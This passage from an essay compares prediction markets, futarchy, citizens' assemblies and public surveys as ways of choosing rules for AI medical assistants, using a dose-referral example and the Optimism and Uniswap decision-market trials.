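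Capping each person's stake would reduce the influence of wealth on a dose rule, but it might also make the price depend more on who happens to take part. PredictIt, a smaller exchange, had a limit of $850 per contract. Party loyalty was plain in its 2016 presidential market, where registered Republicans put 58% of their shares on Trump and registered Democrats put 36%. In 2024 its Brier score was 0.219, worse than the 0.166 to 0.185 of the markets without a cap, though still better than the three models. Crane and Strumpf think the cap keeps people who trade for profit from outweighing people who bet on their own side. PredictIt's high fees may also have contributed.

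### When the people who know are not trading

Hanson's reply assumes that somebody in the market knows the answer. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied 6,150 markets on Manifold, a play-money site, in which people asked about their own futures, such as whether they would go to the gym three times that week. Final prices were 4.4 percentage points higher than the share of questions that resolved yes. In markets on outside events, such as elections or sport, the error was 0.9 points.

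Other traders caused much of this error. In markets on outside events, they pushed prices down on the first day towards how often such things usually happen. They hardly did this in markets on a person's own goal. There the correction came late, and the person whose goal it was supplied 38% of the movement towards the right answer, compared with 9% from the creators of markets on outside events.

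An error of 4.4 points is modest, and half of these markets had nine or fewer outside traders. But when the researchers tried to reduce the error by adjusting later prices using the errors in earlier markets, the forecasts improved by only 1.5%. This was because the prices did not distinguish well between people who would succeed and people who would fail, and no formula could supply that missing information.

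A market on the referral rule would similarly depend on whether people the assistant turns away will actually call a doctor. Many would say they intended to, and a group of traders made up mostly of young men might believe them, as might a panel of toxicologists. Traders who aren't patients could still make a better prediction by paying for a survey of what patients did the last time they needed advice. But nobody will pay for the survey if it costs $20,000 and the whole market holds $8,000.

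Markets can forecast poorly when there is little money to win. Kalshi opened 24 markets on individual seats in the House of Representatives six days before the election, and they attracted $236,000 in total, or less than $10,000 each on average. Their average Brier score was 0.241, barely better than the 0.25 that anyone would get by answering 50% every time. FiveThirtyEight's model did better, scoring 0.192. Six days is a short test, but most policy questions would probably attract as little trading as these did. On Polymarket, 1% of events accounted for 64% of the trading, according to Hosseinzadeh and colleagues.

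### Who accepts an invitation

Organisers of an assembly cannot just draw members from the population, because most people they invite say no. When Taiwan sent 200,000 text messages about deepfakes, thousands of people volunteered, a response rate of between 1% and 5%.

People who accept an invitation to a citizens' assembly differ from those who decline. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, start from the fact that some groups take part at higher rates than others. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) describes the resulting pool of volunteers as typically very skewed. A policy brief from an EU-funded project, summarised in CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens' assemblies* (2026), recommends childcare, transport and digital training, which suggests that people who lack these find it hardest to take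 part.

Assemblies correct for imbalances among volunteers by choosing the panel in a second lottery with quotas. The quotas make the panel look more like the country by giving volunteers unequal chances of a seat. *Maximally Random Sortition* (De Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) gives the example of a 100-person panel that must include between 20 and 23 people with a college degree. Suppose 300 of 500 volunteers have degrees and the panel takes 20 of them. Each graduate then has a 20 in 300 chance of a seat, about 7%, while everyone else has an 80 in 200 chance, or 40%.

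Organisers used to fill quotas with rules of thumb that did not guarantee any volunteer a minimum chance of being selected, according to *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020). Flanigan and colleagues designed algorithms that keep the chances as equal as the quotas allow. The best known, leximin, makes the smallest chance as large as possible, then does the same for the next smallest.

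For example, a panel might need one man and one woman, one of them young and the other older. The volunteers are three young men, three older women, one young woman and one older man. There are ten valid panels, because any young man can sit with any older woman (nine pairs), and the young woman can sit with the older man. If organisers pick one of the ten at random, the young woman and the older man each have a 10% chance of being chosen, and everyone else has a 30% chance. Leximin picks the young woman and the older man 25% of the time and divides the remaining 75% evenly among the other nine panels, so all eight volunteers have a 25% chance.

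The algorithm can reach those equal chances with only four panels by giving each young man a fixed partner among the older women. Nobody's chance changes, but some people can never sit together. De Azevedo and Gölz say that such algorithms, which organisers now use widely, rely on few panels in practice. They propose choosing evenly among all valid panels, or spreading the choice as widely as possible while holding each person's chance at a target. Their basic method worked on 78 of 86 real assembly lotteries. When they left one trait, such as age, out of the quotas, their panels were more likely than leximin's to meet that trait's quotas by chance.

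### What the quotas leave out

A random draw cannot correct for a trait that already skews the pool of volunteers. According to *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025), volunteers usually differ from the public in ideology as well as demographics, and they could easily differ in their attitudes to AI too. People who distrust AI may not want to spend three weekends discussing it at the invitation of a government or a company.

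Suppose half the public is wary of AI and half is comfortable with it, in every age group and among both men and women. Organisers send 20,000 invitations, and people who are comfortable with AI are four times as likely to accept as people who are wary of it.

| | Letters | Acceptance rate | Volunteers | Expected seats out of 100 | Support for the referral rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wary of AI | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 20 | 80% |
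| Comfortable with AI | 10,000 | 4% | 400 | 80 | 30% |

The panel can match the country on age and sex and still have 20 wary members when it should have 50. The referral rule is supported by 80% of wary people and 30% of everyone else, which makes 55% nationally. On the panel, expected support before any discussion is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30%, or 40%, so the rule loses. *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations*, a 2021 blog post, says that quotas "supposedly compensate" for unrepresentative volunteers, and this example supports its doubt.

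The organisers could add a quota for attitudes to AI. They would need a survey to find out how many people are wary, and wary people may refuse surveys too. With 50 seats for each group, a wary volunteer has a 50% chance of a seat and a comfortable one has 12.5%, so a comfortable volunteer could roughly quadruple their chance by lying about their attitude. The 1% of wary people who accept may also be less wary than the 99% who don't. The quota is still better than giving comfortable people 30 seats that should go to wary people, and asking about attitudes on the sign-up form costs almost nothing.

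Separate quotas can also miss people who belong to several small groups at once. A panel could have the right number of disabled people and the right number of migrants but no disabled migrants. The EU project is trying different designs, including a pilot in which people with insecure housing from across Europe deliberate among themselves. A similar meeting on AI medical assistants could bring together people who live far from a clinic and rarely go online. They could tell a larger assembly what happens to them when an assistant refuses to answer, though they would not represent the country.

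### Who answers surveys about AI

The survey company that recruited the 1,002 Americans for the public constitution could not track race, so Huang and colleagues could not check whether the group's racial makeup matched the population's. Participants used a web app, which left out anyone who was not online.

Screening out people unfamiliar with generative AI probably left a bigger gap. Huang and colleagues assumed that this would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it by March 2023. That leaves about four in ten who had not, and they are as likely as anyone to come across a chatbot on a pharmacy's website. They may also be more likely to trust a wrong answer about a dose. The team had first tried to teach pilot participants about AI, but this did not work. Phone or face-to-face interviews might have worked better, but they would have cost more.

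OpenAI's 2025 survey left out the many people who use chatbots but cannot read English. Outside the United States, it averaged only about 37 participants per country. With a random sample of that size, a 50% result could easily be off by 16 percentage points. The survey can suggest where people in different countries might disagree, but it can't show what Kenyans or Brazilians want from a medical assistant. A big AI company could afford larger samples and translated questions, which would fix much of this.

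### People abroad and people not yet born

An American company's rule for its assistant also applies to users in countries whose citizens had no part in choosing it. Those users could still trade in a betting market open to foreigners, and Crane estimates that Americans supplied only about 30% of Polymarket's volume in the year to April 2026. A pharmacist in Lagos, for example, could correct the market's forecast by trading. But the pharmacist could not vote on an American welfare measure, which would leave out overdoses in Nigeria unless American voters chose to include them. The global assembly that Landemore and Tang want would give people abroad a say on values, if organisers could find a fair way to invite them.

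Future people can neither trade in a betting market nor volunteer for a public deliberation. If Hanson's welfare measure discounts the future by 3% a year, welfare a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as welfare today. Voters could choose a lower rate, but the future people it affects would have no vote on it.

Betting markets have particular trouble with the worst risks from AI, because nobody could collect on a bet that AI would kill everyone. An assembly can still consider that risk. Its organisers could also ask a few members to argue on behalf of people born in the next century. Those members could safely assume that future people would want to be alive, but would have to guess what those people would want from AI that gives medical advice.

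## Whether facts and values can be kept apart

Under futarchy, voters decide how bad an overdose is compared with a delay in care, and traders estimate how many of each a rule would cause. This makes sense only if voters can decide before they know the traders' estimates. An assembly that spends a weekend on the referral rule can discuss both questions together without having to separate them, although its members may lose track of which one they are arguing about.

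### Citizens choose the aims and others choose the means

The philosopher Thomas Christiano (2019), in *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, defends a similar division of labour for ordinary democracy. Citizens choose the values that society pursues and the trade-offs between them, and the rest of the state works out how to achieve them. The values can include rights as well as outcomes. The choices have to be definite enough to guide policy, so citizens would have to say roughly how many delays they would accept to prevent one overdose, not just that safety matters.

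Christiano argues that choosing the means to society's aims takes a great deal of social science. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Values-Only Voting?* (2017) quotes his view that spreading such knowledge to everyone "would require that we abandon the division of labor in society." But society does not generally recognise experts on the aims themselves. Some people may think about aims better than others, but a diverse public would never agree on who they are. For example, a toxicologist knows more than a bus driver about lethal doses but has no special authority on how much risk an adult should be free to take.

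In the post *Values-Only Voting?*, the philosopher Jason Brennan compares the proposal to a yacht owner who names the destination and leaves the sailing to a captain. The owner can tell whether the yacht has reached Bermuda or Haiti, but voters have a harder time judging results. If they elect a party whose only aim is full employment and unemployment doubles in four years, the party may have governed badly, or it may have done as well as anyone could have in a slump. Voters would need social science they lack to tell which. Christiano accepts part of this objection and calls his model "incomplete", because people who choose aims also need some confidence that society is pursuing them.

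Christiano leaves the means to legislators and experts, while Hanson leaves them to traders, under the slogan "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". According to *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy* (Prijić-Samaržija, 2015), Christiano himself argues against giving experts a privileged place in decisions, since people cannot agree on who deserves it. A market does not need that agreement, because traders who forecast badly lose money. But a voter who sees the health index fall after the referral rule becomes law still cannot tell whether the rule failed or an epidemic struck. The bets on the rejected option have been refunded and cannot help, so the voter has to trust the market's general record.

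Brennan also doubts that citizens are competent to choose aims. He argues that bias and weak incentives affect moral thinking too, and that many students in the introductory classes Christiano used to teach could not grasp basic questions in political philosophy, even with grades at stake. If he is right, the problem affects surveys and assemblies as much as futarchy, so his argument is a reason to doubt democracy in general.

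### Voting as a way to express something

In *Where do I disagree with Robin Hanson?* (Marginal Revolution, 2007), the economist Tyler Cowen predicts that futarchy could succeed only on "a very partial basis". He doubts that people can easily separate values from beliefs. He also thinks democracy matters less for finding the best policies than for letting people express themselves and keeping up public morale and cohesion.

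Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that he "never said fact-value separation was easy" and that he agrees about the other functions of government. He still thinks decision markets are worth trying on a small scale. In his longer paper, he adds that people who vote only on values could still express themselves by voting, but they would express values rather than mistaken beliefs about policy.

That reply works for someone whose message is "protect patients", but it works less well for someone who wants to vote against machines giving medical advice, because that person wants to express a view about the rule itself. Cowen's point about expression is therefore a real drawback of futarchy, but it does not show that traders would choose worse rules. The drawback is probably tiny for a default setting in a chatbot. It would be much larger for a decision on whether anyone may build superintelligence,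 which many people would want to make themselves.

### How much evidence is enough

Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that values enter science when a scientist accepts a hypothesis. No evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so the scientist has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want much more evidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers now call this problem inductive risk.

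Suppose a panel of toxicologists must declare whether detailed answers about doses are safe, and puts the probability that they are at *p*. If wrongly calling them safe is 19 times as bad as wrongly calling them dangerous, the panel should say "safe" only when

19 × (1 − *p*) < *p*, which means *p* > 95%.

If the two mistakes are equally bad, any probability above 50% is enough. A panel that requires 95% out of habit is treating one mistake as 19 times as bad as the other, without asking the public whether it agrees.

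In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Richard Jeffrey (1956) replied to Rudner that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses. They should report probabilities and let other people apply their own values. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor who might give it to a child needs more certainty than a vet who might give it to a pet monkey, so a single verdict of "safe" would not suit both, but each can use the same probability to decide. Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that anyone who reports a probability of 30% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 30%. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he admitted that his view required a satisfactory theory of probability and faced difficulties that might be fatal.

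A betting market comes close to what Jeffrey wanted. The estimated chance of a rise in overdoses, say 30%, comes from the price set by many trades, in which each trader weighs the risk to their own money, so nobody has to declare it. The public's values enter through the welfare measure. Rudner's argument is therefore more damaging to an expert panel that certifies a rule as safe than to futarchy.

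His problem returns in Hanson's rule that a proposal passes only if the price gap is clear. If the gap has to be four points, a proposal that traders expect to raise the health index by three points fails. Requiring this margin means treating a mistaken change as worse than a mistaken refusal to change, which is a value judgement. Hanson would start with a very cautious test and let traders approve a looser one if they expected it to raise welfare. The welfare measure would then determine how much caution is worthwhile.

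Officials who count overdoses face the same problem. Suppose ten deaths each have a 60% chance of having been overdoses. A coroner who records an overdose whenever it is more likely than not would count ten, while one who requires near certainty would count none. If both followed Jeffrey's advice, they would each record 0.6 of an overdose per death, or six in all.

### Words that describe and judge at once

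In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam (2004) attacked the idea that facts and values fall into separate classes. One of his examples is the word "cruel", which people use to describe and evaluate at the same time (First Things, *Fact/Value Dichotomy*). Putnam concluded that nobody can state the descriptive part of its meaning "without using the word 'cruel' or a synonym" (quoted in Mises Review). R. M. Hare, an earlier philosopher, thought that anyone could split such a word into a description and a judgement, so "cruel" might mean "causing great suffering", plus disapproval. But a surgeon who operated before anaesthetics caused great suffering without being cruel.

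Like Putnam, Millgram rejects the fact-value distinction, but in *Thick Ethical Concepts and the Fact-Value Distinction* he thinks it is too good to be true that the mere existence of thick ethical terms could refute it.

Futarchy can still work even if Putnam is right. Suppose representatives want the welfare measure to include cruel refusals, such as an assistant turning away someone in severe pain who lives hours from a clinic. They cannot write a checklist that identifies every case, but they could have a jury read 1,000 randomly chosen conversations each year and count the refusals it considers cruel. Traders could then bet on the count. Hanson similarly suggests having independent commissions rank the beauty and comfort of city centres.

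So traders need only a jury whose verdicts they can forecast, not a definition of cruelty. But the public could no longer finish its work on values before trading starts, because the jury would have to judge each case afterwards. The meaning of the score could also change over time. If people got used to machines turning them away, later juries might find fewer refusals cruel, and the score would improve even though patients were treated no better.

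### Finding out what an aim costs

Brennan's remaining objection is that voters cannot form sensible aims until they know what they would have to give up to achieve them. For example, a voter might say that an overdose is 100 times as bad as a delay, picturing a delay as an afternoon's wait for heartburn tablets. The voter might then learn that a typical delay means a parent sitting up all night with a feverish child, unsure how much medicine is safe, and change the figure to 40. The new fact would have changed the voter's values, or at least the number used to express them. Christiano expects this, and says people may rethink their aims once they see what a society pursuing them is like.

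This objection would be fatal to a futarchy whose citizens set the weights permanently. It is less serious for Hanson's version, in which representatives can revise the measure and a further market can block a proposal expected to do badly under next year's definition. That market helps only if the change of mind comes within the year and traders foresee it. Representatives could also open separate markets on overdoses and delays, and set the weights after seeing both forecasts. An assembly has an advantage here because its members can hear from the parent and the pharmacist on the same day and revise their view of what matters before they vote.

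### Forecasts inside the public's principles

The 1,002 Americans who helped to write a constitution for a chatbot were supposed to supply values. Many of the principles in the list that Anthropic published also need a forecast before anyone can apply them:

| Principle, shortened | The value in it | The forecast it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Be "least likely to be used for scams" | Fraud is bad | Who is asking, and what they will do with the answer |
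| Be "most likely to promote good mental health" | Mental health matters | How the user will feel and behave weeks later |
| Do not injure people or let them come to harm through inaction | Harm matters whether it comes from acting or from failing to act | What the user will do with an answer, and what they will do without one |
| Be "less likely to threaten humanity" | Human survival matters | Whether an answer makes a catastrophe more likely |

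In the medicine case, the principle about inaction could support either rule. Someone who expects detailed answers to cause overdoses will read it as a reason to refer patients elsewhere, while someone who expects referrals to leave patients without help will read it as a reason to answer. Both could have voted "agree" on Polis without noticing that they disagreed. Applying the principle that an answer should be "most respectful" takes much less forecasting, but "respectful", like "cruel", mixes description with moral judgment.

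When a principle is about scams or mental health, the grader model that applies it in training has to predict consequences. The public constitution therefore also splits the work: citizens supply the aims and an AI model makes the forecasts. Nobody in that process later checks whether the user's mental health improved. Hanson's traders would at least lose money if they were wrong about a rule that went into force.

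### How one weight changes the rule

The harm score in the running example was 640 points for the answering rule and 580 for the referral rule. Suppose those totals come from the overdoses and delays in the table below, and representatives are considering also counting adults who feel the assistant wrongly refused to help them. The figures are invented, but everyone in the example accepts them as forecasts.

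| Per million users in a year | Answering rule | Referral rule |
|---|---|---|
| Overdoses | 5 | 2 |
| Delays in care | 140 | 380 |
| Adults who feel wrongly refused | 20 | 500 |

If a delay always counts as one point, the choice depends on the other two weights:

| Points per overdose | Points per refusal | Answering score | Referral score | Rule chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 640 | 580 | Referral |
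| 50 | 0 | 390 | 480 | Answering |
| 100 | 0.1 | 642 | 630 | Referral |
| 100 | 0.2 | 644 | 680 | Answering |

If refusals are not counted, the choice changes when an overdose is worth 80 points. Each refusal is worth only a fraction of a point, but there are so many that moving from a tenth of a point to a fifth reverses the result. A representative would have to know whether one overdose is as bad as 1,000 refusals or only 500, and few people have had a reason to form an opinion on that.

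Voters will also disagree, and someone has to combine their answers. Suppose three voters ignore refusals and value an overdose at 20, 60 and 200 points. Two of the three would choose the answering rule. The median weight, 60, also selects it, but the average, 93, selects referral. Nor does the median always follow the majority once there are two weights to set:

| Voter | Points per overdose | Points per refusal | Rule the voter would choose |
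|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 0.2 | Answering |
| Ben | 70 | 0 | Answering |
| Chloe | 120 | 0 | Referral |
| Median of each weight | 100 | 0 | Referral |

All three of these voters agree on the facts, and two of them want the answering rule, but the official measure built from their values selects the referral rule. A direct vote on the rules would have selected the answering rule.

Deciding whom to count also means choosing weights. Hanson suggests, as an illustration, giving any person anywhere a 10% weight in a nation's welfare measure. If an American overdose counted for 100 points, one in Nigeria would count for 10. A rule that prevented three overdoses in the United States and caused 20 in Nigeria would pass, by 300 points to 200.

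Representatives who can see the forecasts can choose weights that produce the rule they already wanted. Hanson considers an extreme case, in which they add a huge bonus to the measure if a particular road gets built. He would let courts strike out such a term, and says that at worst the country would return to something like familiar democracy. A judge could spot the road bonus, but would find it much harder to object to a representative who sincerely claims that an overdose is worth 79 points rather than 81.

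In *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that five of the ten objections he is answering describe the problem of making policy and so apply to any solution. Governments do have to weigh many values under great uncertainty, whatever procedure they use. But a legislature can pass a dose rule without agreeing on how much weight to give an overdose. Its members may support the same rule for different reasons, and they can treat the next case differently if the result seems wrong. Futarchy needs that weight as a number in advance. This makes the trade-off public, which is a benefit, but a small mistake in the weight then affects every rule the market chooses.

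### When the score improves and the patients do not

Even if representatives find weights that everybody likes, the measure can still go wrong. Under Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. This can happen even if nobody falsifies a record.

Suppose the harm score counts only people who use the assistant. Somebody proposes to keep the answering rule but bar the 1% of users who seem most likely to overdose. They account for four of the five overdoses per million users, so the score falls from 640 to about 240, far below the referral rule's 580. But the barred users turn to an online forum with worse advice, and seven of them overdose instead of four, which raises the total from five to eight. If the score counted everyone, it would be about 940.

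Even if traders foresee all of this, they will still price the proposal at 240, because that is what the contract pays, and the proposal will pass. Better forecasting makes the problem worse, since skilled traders are more likely to recognise a proposal that exploits a gap in the measure.

Hanson accepts that traders would favour policies that push measured welfare above real welfare as readily as policies that raise real welfare. He mentions the proverbial Soviet factory that was rewarded for the weight of its nails and produced a few enormous ones. He replies that businesses routinely cope with imperfect measures of performance, and that any government that uses crude statistics runs the same risk. He also explains why futarchy might do better than a school that pays teachers by test results. Such teachers neglect whatever the tests leave out, and adding a very noisy measure of the rest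 would make their pay risky. Traders have no such work to neglect and mind risk much less, so a welfare measure can include things that officials can measure only roughly.

That is a good answer for traders, but the AI company and the people who write proposals are in the teacher's position, because their conduct affects the score. The obvious repair is to count overdoses in the whole population, though this would make the score noisier. A market on next year's definition of welfare could also block the proposal if traders expected representatives to notice the trick and correct the definition. An assembly would need neither repair, because its members could read the proposal and vote against it, provided somebody told them what would happen to the barred users.

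### Outcomes on which bets cannot settle well

Some effects of a rule may take decades to appear. If people stop asking pharmacists for advice, for example, pharmacists might slowly lose the skill of giving it. A trader who spots a contract underpriced by 10% but must wait 20 years for the payout earns an extra return of only about 0.5% a year. Officials would also have to keep calculating welfare under every definition ever used. To avoid that, Hanson suggests defining total welfare as a combination of this year's welfare and total welfare as officials will define it next year. Bets could then refer to a nearer date, but next year's total would depend on the total for the year after, and so on. Traders could share a mistaken belief about the 2060s for a generation before events showed it was wrong.

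Rare disasters are hard to price even over short periods. Suppose a rule for AI models raises the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, and the disaster would take the health index from 60 to zero. Over ten years the extra risk is about 0.1%, which should lower the price by 0.06 points. That is too small to notice in a market where offers to buy and sell are two points apart. Even under the riskier rule, there is about a 99.8% chance that no disaster happens in those ten years, so traders who ignore the danger hardly ever lose money.

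Human extinction distorts the price in a different way, because traders ignore outcomes in which nobody is left to pay them. Suppose fast AI development would bring the index to 80 if people survive but carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, while slow development would bring it to 70 with no such risk. The prices would be 80 and 70, so the market would choose fast development. If extinction counts as zero, the expected index is actually 64 under fast development and 70 under slow development.

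Hanson would ignore this bias if it were small. If it were large, he would add to the welfare measure an estimate of the risks a country had taken and survived. After ten years of fast development, a panel might conclude that there had been a 20% chance of extinction, and officials would publish a score of 0.8 × 80 = 64. Traders who expected that verdict would price fast development at 64, and the slower course would win. But nobody could ever check whether 20% was right. Traders would be forecasting the panel's opinion, so the decision would depend on the kind of expert judgement that futarchy was meant to replace. An assembly would also have to rely on experts about extinction, but its members would know that they were.

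Duties are hard to score because people do not always treat them as quantities. Hanson allows the measure to include actions that people consider good or bad in themselves, so representatives could subtract 10 points each time an assistant lies to a patient. If an overdose subtracts 100 points, the market would approve nine lies to prevent one overdose. Even if each lie subtracted a million points, a rule that made the assistant lie once to prevent two lies elsewhere would improve the score. No finite penalty can express the belief that an assistant must never lie. An infinite penalty would make the score useless for everything else, since the smallest change in the chance of a lie would outweigh any number of overdoses.

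Members of the public can write a prohibition directly. One principle in the public constitution includes the instruction "Do NOT choose responses that show users how to harm themselves." Futarchy can also have prohibitions if they are kept outside the measure, and Hanson would allow a constitution that lets courts reject policies that violate stated rights. Judges would then decide whether a refusal to give a dose violates a patient's autonomy, and the market would choose only among the rules the judges allowed. This is probably the best arrangement for duties, but it takes some of the most disputed questions away from both voters and traders.

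### Letting juries test the measure

Hanson's usual answer to the difficulty of choosing weights is to build the measure gradually. Representatives would start with something like GDP and consider amendments, and both sides would point to real or imagined choices that the new version got right or wrong. A footnote in his paper describes a bolder idea from Peter McCluskey, in which nobody votes on weights at all. Applied to medicine doses, it might work like this:

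1. Representatives decide what kinds of test cases to use. Each case asks for a choice between two outcomes, such as five overdoses with 140 delays or two overdoses with 380 delays.
2. Anyone can propose a formula for scoring outcomes.
3. Traders bet on how often each formula will disagree with a jury, and the formula with the lowest forecast error rate becomes the official measure.
4. Later, a jury considers a random selection of the cases and says which outcome it prefers in each. If it judges 50 cases and a formula disagrees with it on six, that formula's error rate is 12%, and the bets settle on that figure.

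Traders would in effect be betting on values, or at least on what a jury will say about them. The plan has clear advantages over a vote on weights. Jurors compare whole outcomes, which is easier than deciding how many points a refusal is worth, and they can learn what a delay is like before they choose. Because the cases are selected at random, nobody can tailor a formula to the few the jury will see.

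An error rate of 12% might still be too high, because the rate would rise once the formula was in use. People who write proposals would look for outcomes that the formula scores too generously, so the cases it gets wrong would be common among the proposals that reach the market. Representatives could respond by drawing the test cases from real proposals. Even then, jurors can judge only what they read in the description. If the description includes the number of overdoses among users but omits the people whom the assistant has barred, the jury will prefer the same outcome as the faulty formula, and the test will record no error.

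## What happened when a market and a committee made the same choice

In 2025, the blockchain network Optimism tested whether traders choose better than a committee. A play-money decision market and Optimism's Grants Council, the committee that normally awards grants to projects built on the network, each chose five projects from the same list of 22. Optimism then measured the results.

### How the trial worked

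Each winning project received 100,000 OP, Optimism's own token. The goal was to increase "total value locked", the dollar value of what people have deposited in a project's software, for instance to earn interest by lending it out. Optimism counted deposits on the Superchain, its name for a group of linked networks, and compared the average for the week ending 20 March with the average for the week ending 12 June. Anyone could look up the result within three months, whereas a trader in Hanson's health market would wait ten years.

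Optimism had set this goal in advance, so the trial compared two ways of judging consequences. It can't show whether voters or an assembly would choose better goals.

According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, 430 forecasters made 5,898 trades. These figures exclude 4,122 accounts, about nine in ten of those that signed up, which the organisers removed as suspected bots. Optimism consulted Hanson on the design and promised real tokens to the most successful forecasters. Newcomers started with 50 play tokens, and people with a record in Optimism's governance got more, to mimic the larger sums that knowledgeable people might bet in a real market. The organisers had expected people with such a record to be the keenest, but they made up only 11.4% of the forecasters.

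### What each side picked

The market and the council agreed on two projects, Rocket Pool and SuperForm. The table shows every project that either side put in its top five.

| Project | Market's rank | Traders' forecast of growth | Council's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket Pool | 1 | $59 million | 2 |
| SuperForm | 2 | $48 million | 3 |
| Balancer & Beets | 3 | $47 million | 6 |
| Avantis | 4 | $44 million | Below 10 |
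| Polynomial | 5 | $41.2 million | Below 10 |
| Extra Finance | 7 | $39.7 million | 1 |
| Reservoir | 8 | $38.8 million | 5 |
| Gyroscope | 10 | $37.4 million | 4 |

Two shared picks are weak evidence that the market and the council chose projects for the same merits, because two random lists of five from 22 projects would have at least two projects in common about 31% of the time.

Deposits in the market's picks grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the council's. Most of that lead came from Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point behind Reservoir. A slightly higher score from the council would have removed most of the difference. A random draw of five names would have included Balancer & Beets 23% of the time. The trial therefore gives little reason to think that the market would win again, though it suggests that 430 people, most of them new to Optimism's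 governance, did no worse than the council.

The market's picks also had more uneven results. They included the two projects whose deposits grew most, but also the worst performer that either side picked. Optimism suggests that forecasters were more willing to take risks. Prizes for the top forecasters may have encouraged this, since someone who wants to finish first with play money gains little from a cautious bet. A regulator choosing a dose rule might reasonably prefer a committee that avoids the worst options, even if it also misses the best, because a risky rule could injure people, while a failed grant wastes only money.

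The market and the committee both made a bad mistake with Rocket Pool. One ranked it first and the other second, but its deposits on the Superchain stayed at zero. Rocket Pool issues a token that people can deposit with other projects, and Optimism thinks the growth of that token was confused with the growth of deposits in Rocket Pool itself. Traders betting on a dose rule could similarly misread which overdoses count.

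### Forecasts that were far too high

Traders forecast a total of about $239 million in growth for the market's five winners. According to a council member's comment on the results, the actual growth was about $31 million, so the forecasts were roughly $200 million too high. The traders also expected more growth than the projects themselves did.

Optimism offers several explanations. Nobody lost real money by exaggerating, and people who wanted a project to win could push its forecast up. The market also opened with 50 million play tokens of liquidity, which may have given people a starting figure to guess from. The ten highest forecasts were all between $37 million and $59 million, which fits that explanation.

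An error that raises every forecast equally does not change the ranking, so traders can be badly wrong about amounts and still choose well. But they can't safely use such forecasts to decide whether any grant is worth its cost. Unequal errors can change the ranking, for example if supporters of the referral rule push up only the "with" price. A small error in one forecast could have changed the result at Optimism, where Polynomial and Silo were both forecast at about $41.2 million and Polynomial won the last grant by about $36,000.

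The deposit figures are also flawed, because the dollar value of a deposit changes with the price of whatever people deposited. Suppose a project holds 10,000 units of ether, a cryptocurrency, at $2,000 each. Depositors withdraw 1,000 units, and the price rises to $2,600. The remaining 9,000 are worth $23.4 million, so the dollar value of the deposits has risen by $3.4 million even though a tenth of the ether is gone. A comment from the council's side in *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance* says that Balancer & Beets had lost deposits when measured in ether, and that the council had marked it down for using grants inefficiently. Measuring in ether can also distort the results, since a project holding dollar-linked coins would seem to shrink whenever ether rose. But the objection is serious, because the market's lead depends on Balancer & Beets.

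### Whether the grants caused the growth

Picking projects that grow is easier than picking projects that grow *because of* a grant. A follow-up, Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, used a regression discontinuity design to try to measure the grants' effect. This method compares cases just above a cut-off with cases just below it, on the assumption that little except luck separates them. Polynomial and Silo, for example, had almost identical forecasts, but only Polynomial received money from the market's round.

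The organisers used 8,514 daily deposit figures from December 2024 to June 2025. At first, receiving a grant seemed to increase deposits. After the organisers allowed for each project's earlier trend, the effect was still positive but no longer statistically significant. For example, if a project's deposits were already rising by $1 million a month, a rise of $3 million in the three months after a grant would probably have happened without it.

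The analysis could easily have missed a modest effect, so it does not show that the grants failed. Its thousands of daily figures came from only five funded projects and 17 unfunded ones, and only one pair was really close to the cut-off.

The market may also have favoured projects that needed the money least. Traders predicted how much each project would grow *if it received a grant*. Unlike Hanson's design, the trial had no second market on growth without a grant for comparison. An AI developer that predicted only how much harm to expect under each of 22 safety projects could make the same mistake and fund work on a problem that was already disappearing.

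### Whether the council was a fair opponent

The council member who commented on the results called the council "a poor control group". Normally the council looks closely at how an applicant plans to spend a grant, but in this trial, the member wrote, it received little more than names on a spreadsheet. The member left some voting slots blank, and suggested comparing the market with a random selection instead.

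The organisers replied that the council was free to run the process as it liked and that they had advised it to handle these applications as usual. They had wanted to compare the market with a council that gathers its own information, but the council chose to do something else.

Even if the organisers are right about who was responsible, the market competed against a committee that was not doing its normal work. Optimism attributes $65.3 million of net new deposits to the council's regular deposit-focused grants that season. That suggests the council can do well when it has proper applications to assess, but the organisers estimated the figure by a different method, so it is not directly comparable with the $31 million.

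An AI company could run a better comparison. It could have traders and a committee of toxicologists each choose five of 22 versions of a dose rule, pick five of the 22 at random, and then test all 22 in a randomised trial. This would work for effects that appear within weeks, such as whether users follow a referral, but would be impractical for overdoses, because each group would need millions of users.

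### Uniswap's trial with real money

Optimism's organisers thought that real money would improve the forecasts. The Uniswap Foundation, which supports a cryptocurrency exchange run by software, tried real-money betting in July 2025. Four lending projects competed for $100,000, and traders spent five days betting on how much each would hold in deposits a month later on Unichain, Uniswap's own network (Geer, 2025, *Conditional Funding Markets Launch for Unichain Lending Protocols*). Morpho won the contest (*Winner of Unichain growth CFM 1*, 2025).

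Morpho's deposits then averaged $207 million over 30 days, according to Walsh (2025), in *Uniswap Foundation Ecosystem Update*. That beat the $185 million that Morpho had predicted for itself. But Liam, who wrote Morpho's application, had also estimated what would happen without the grant, as had Kanv, in *Unichain growth CFM 1*, for a losing candidate called Euler:

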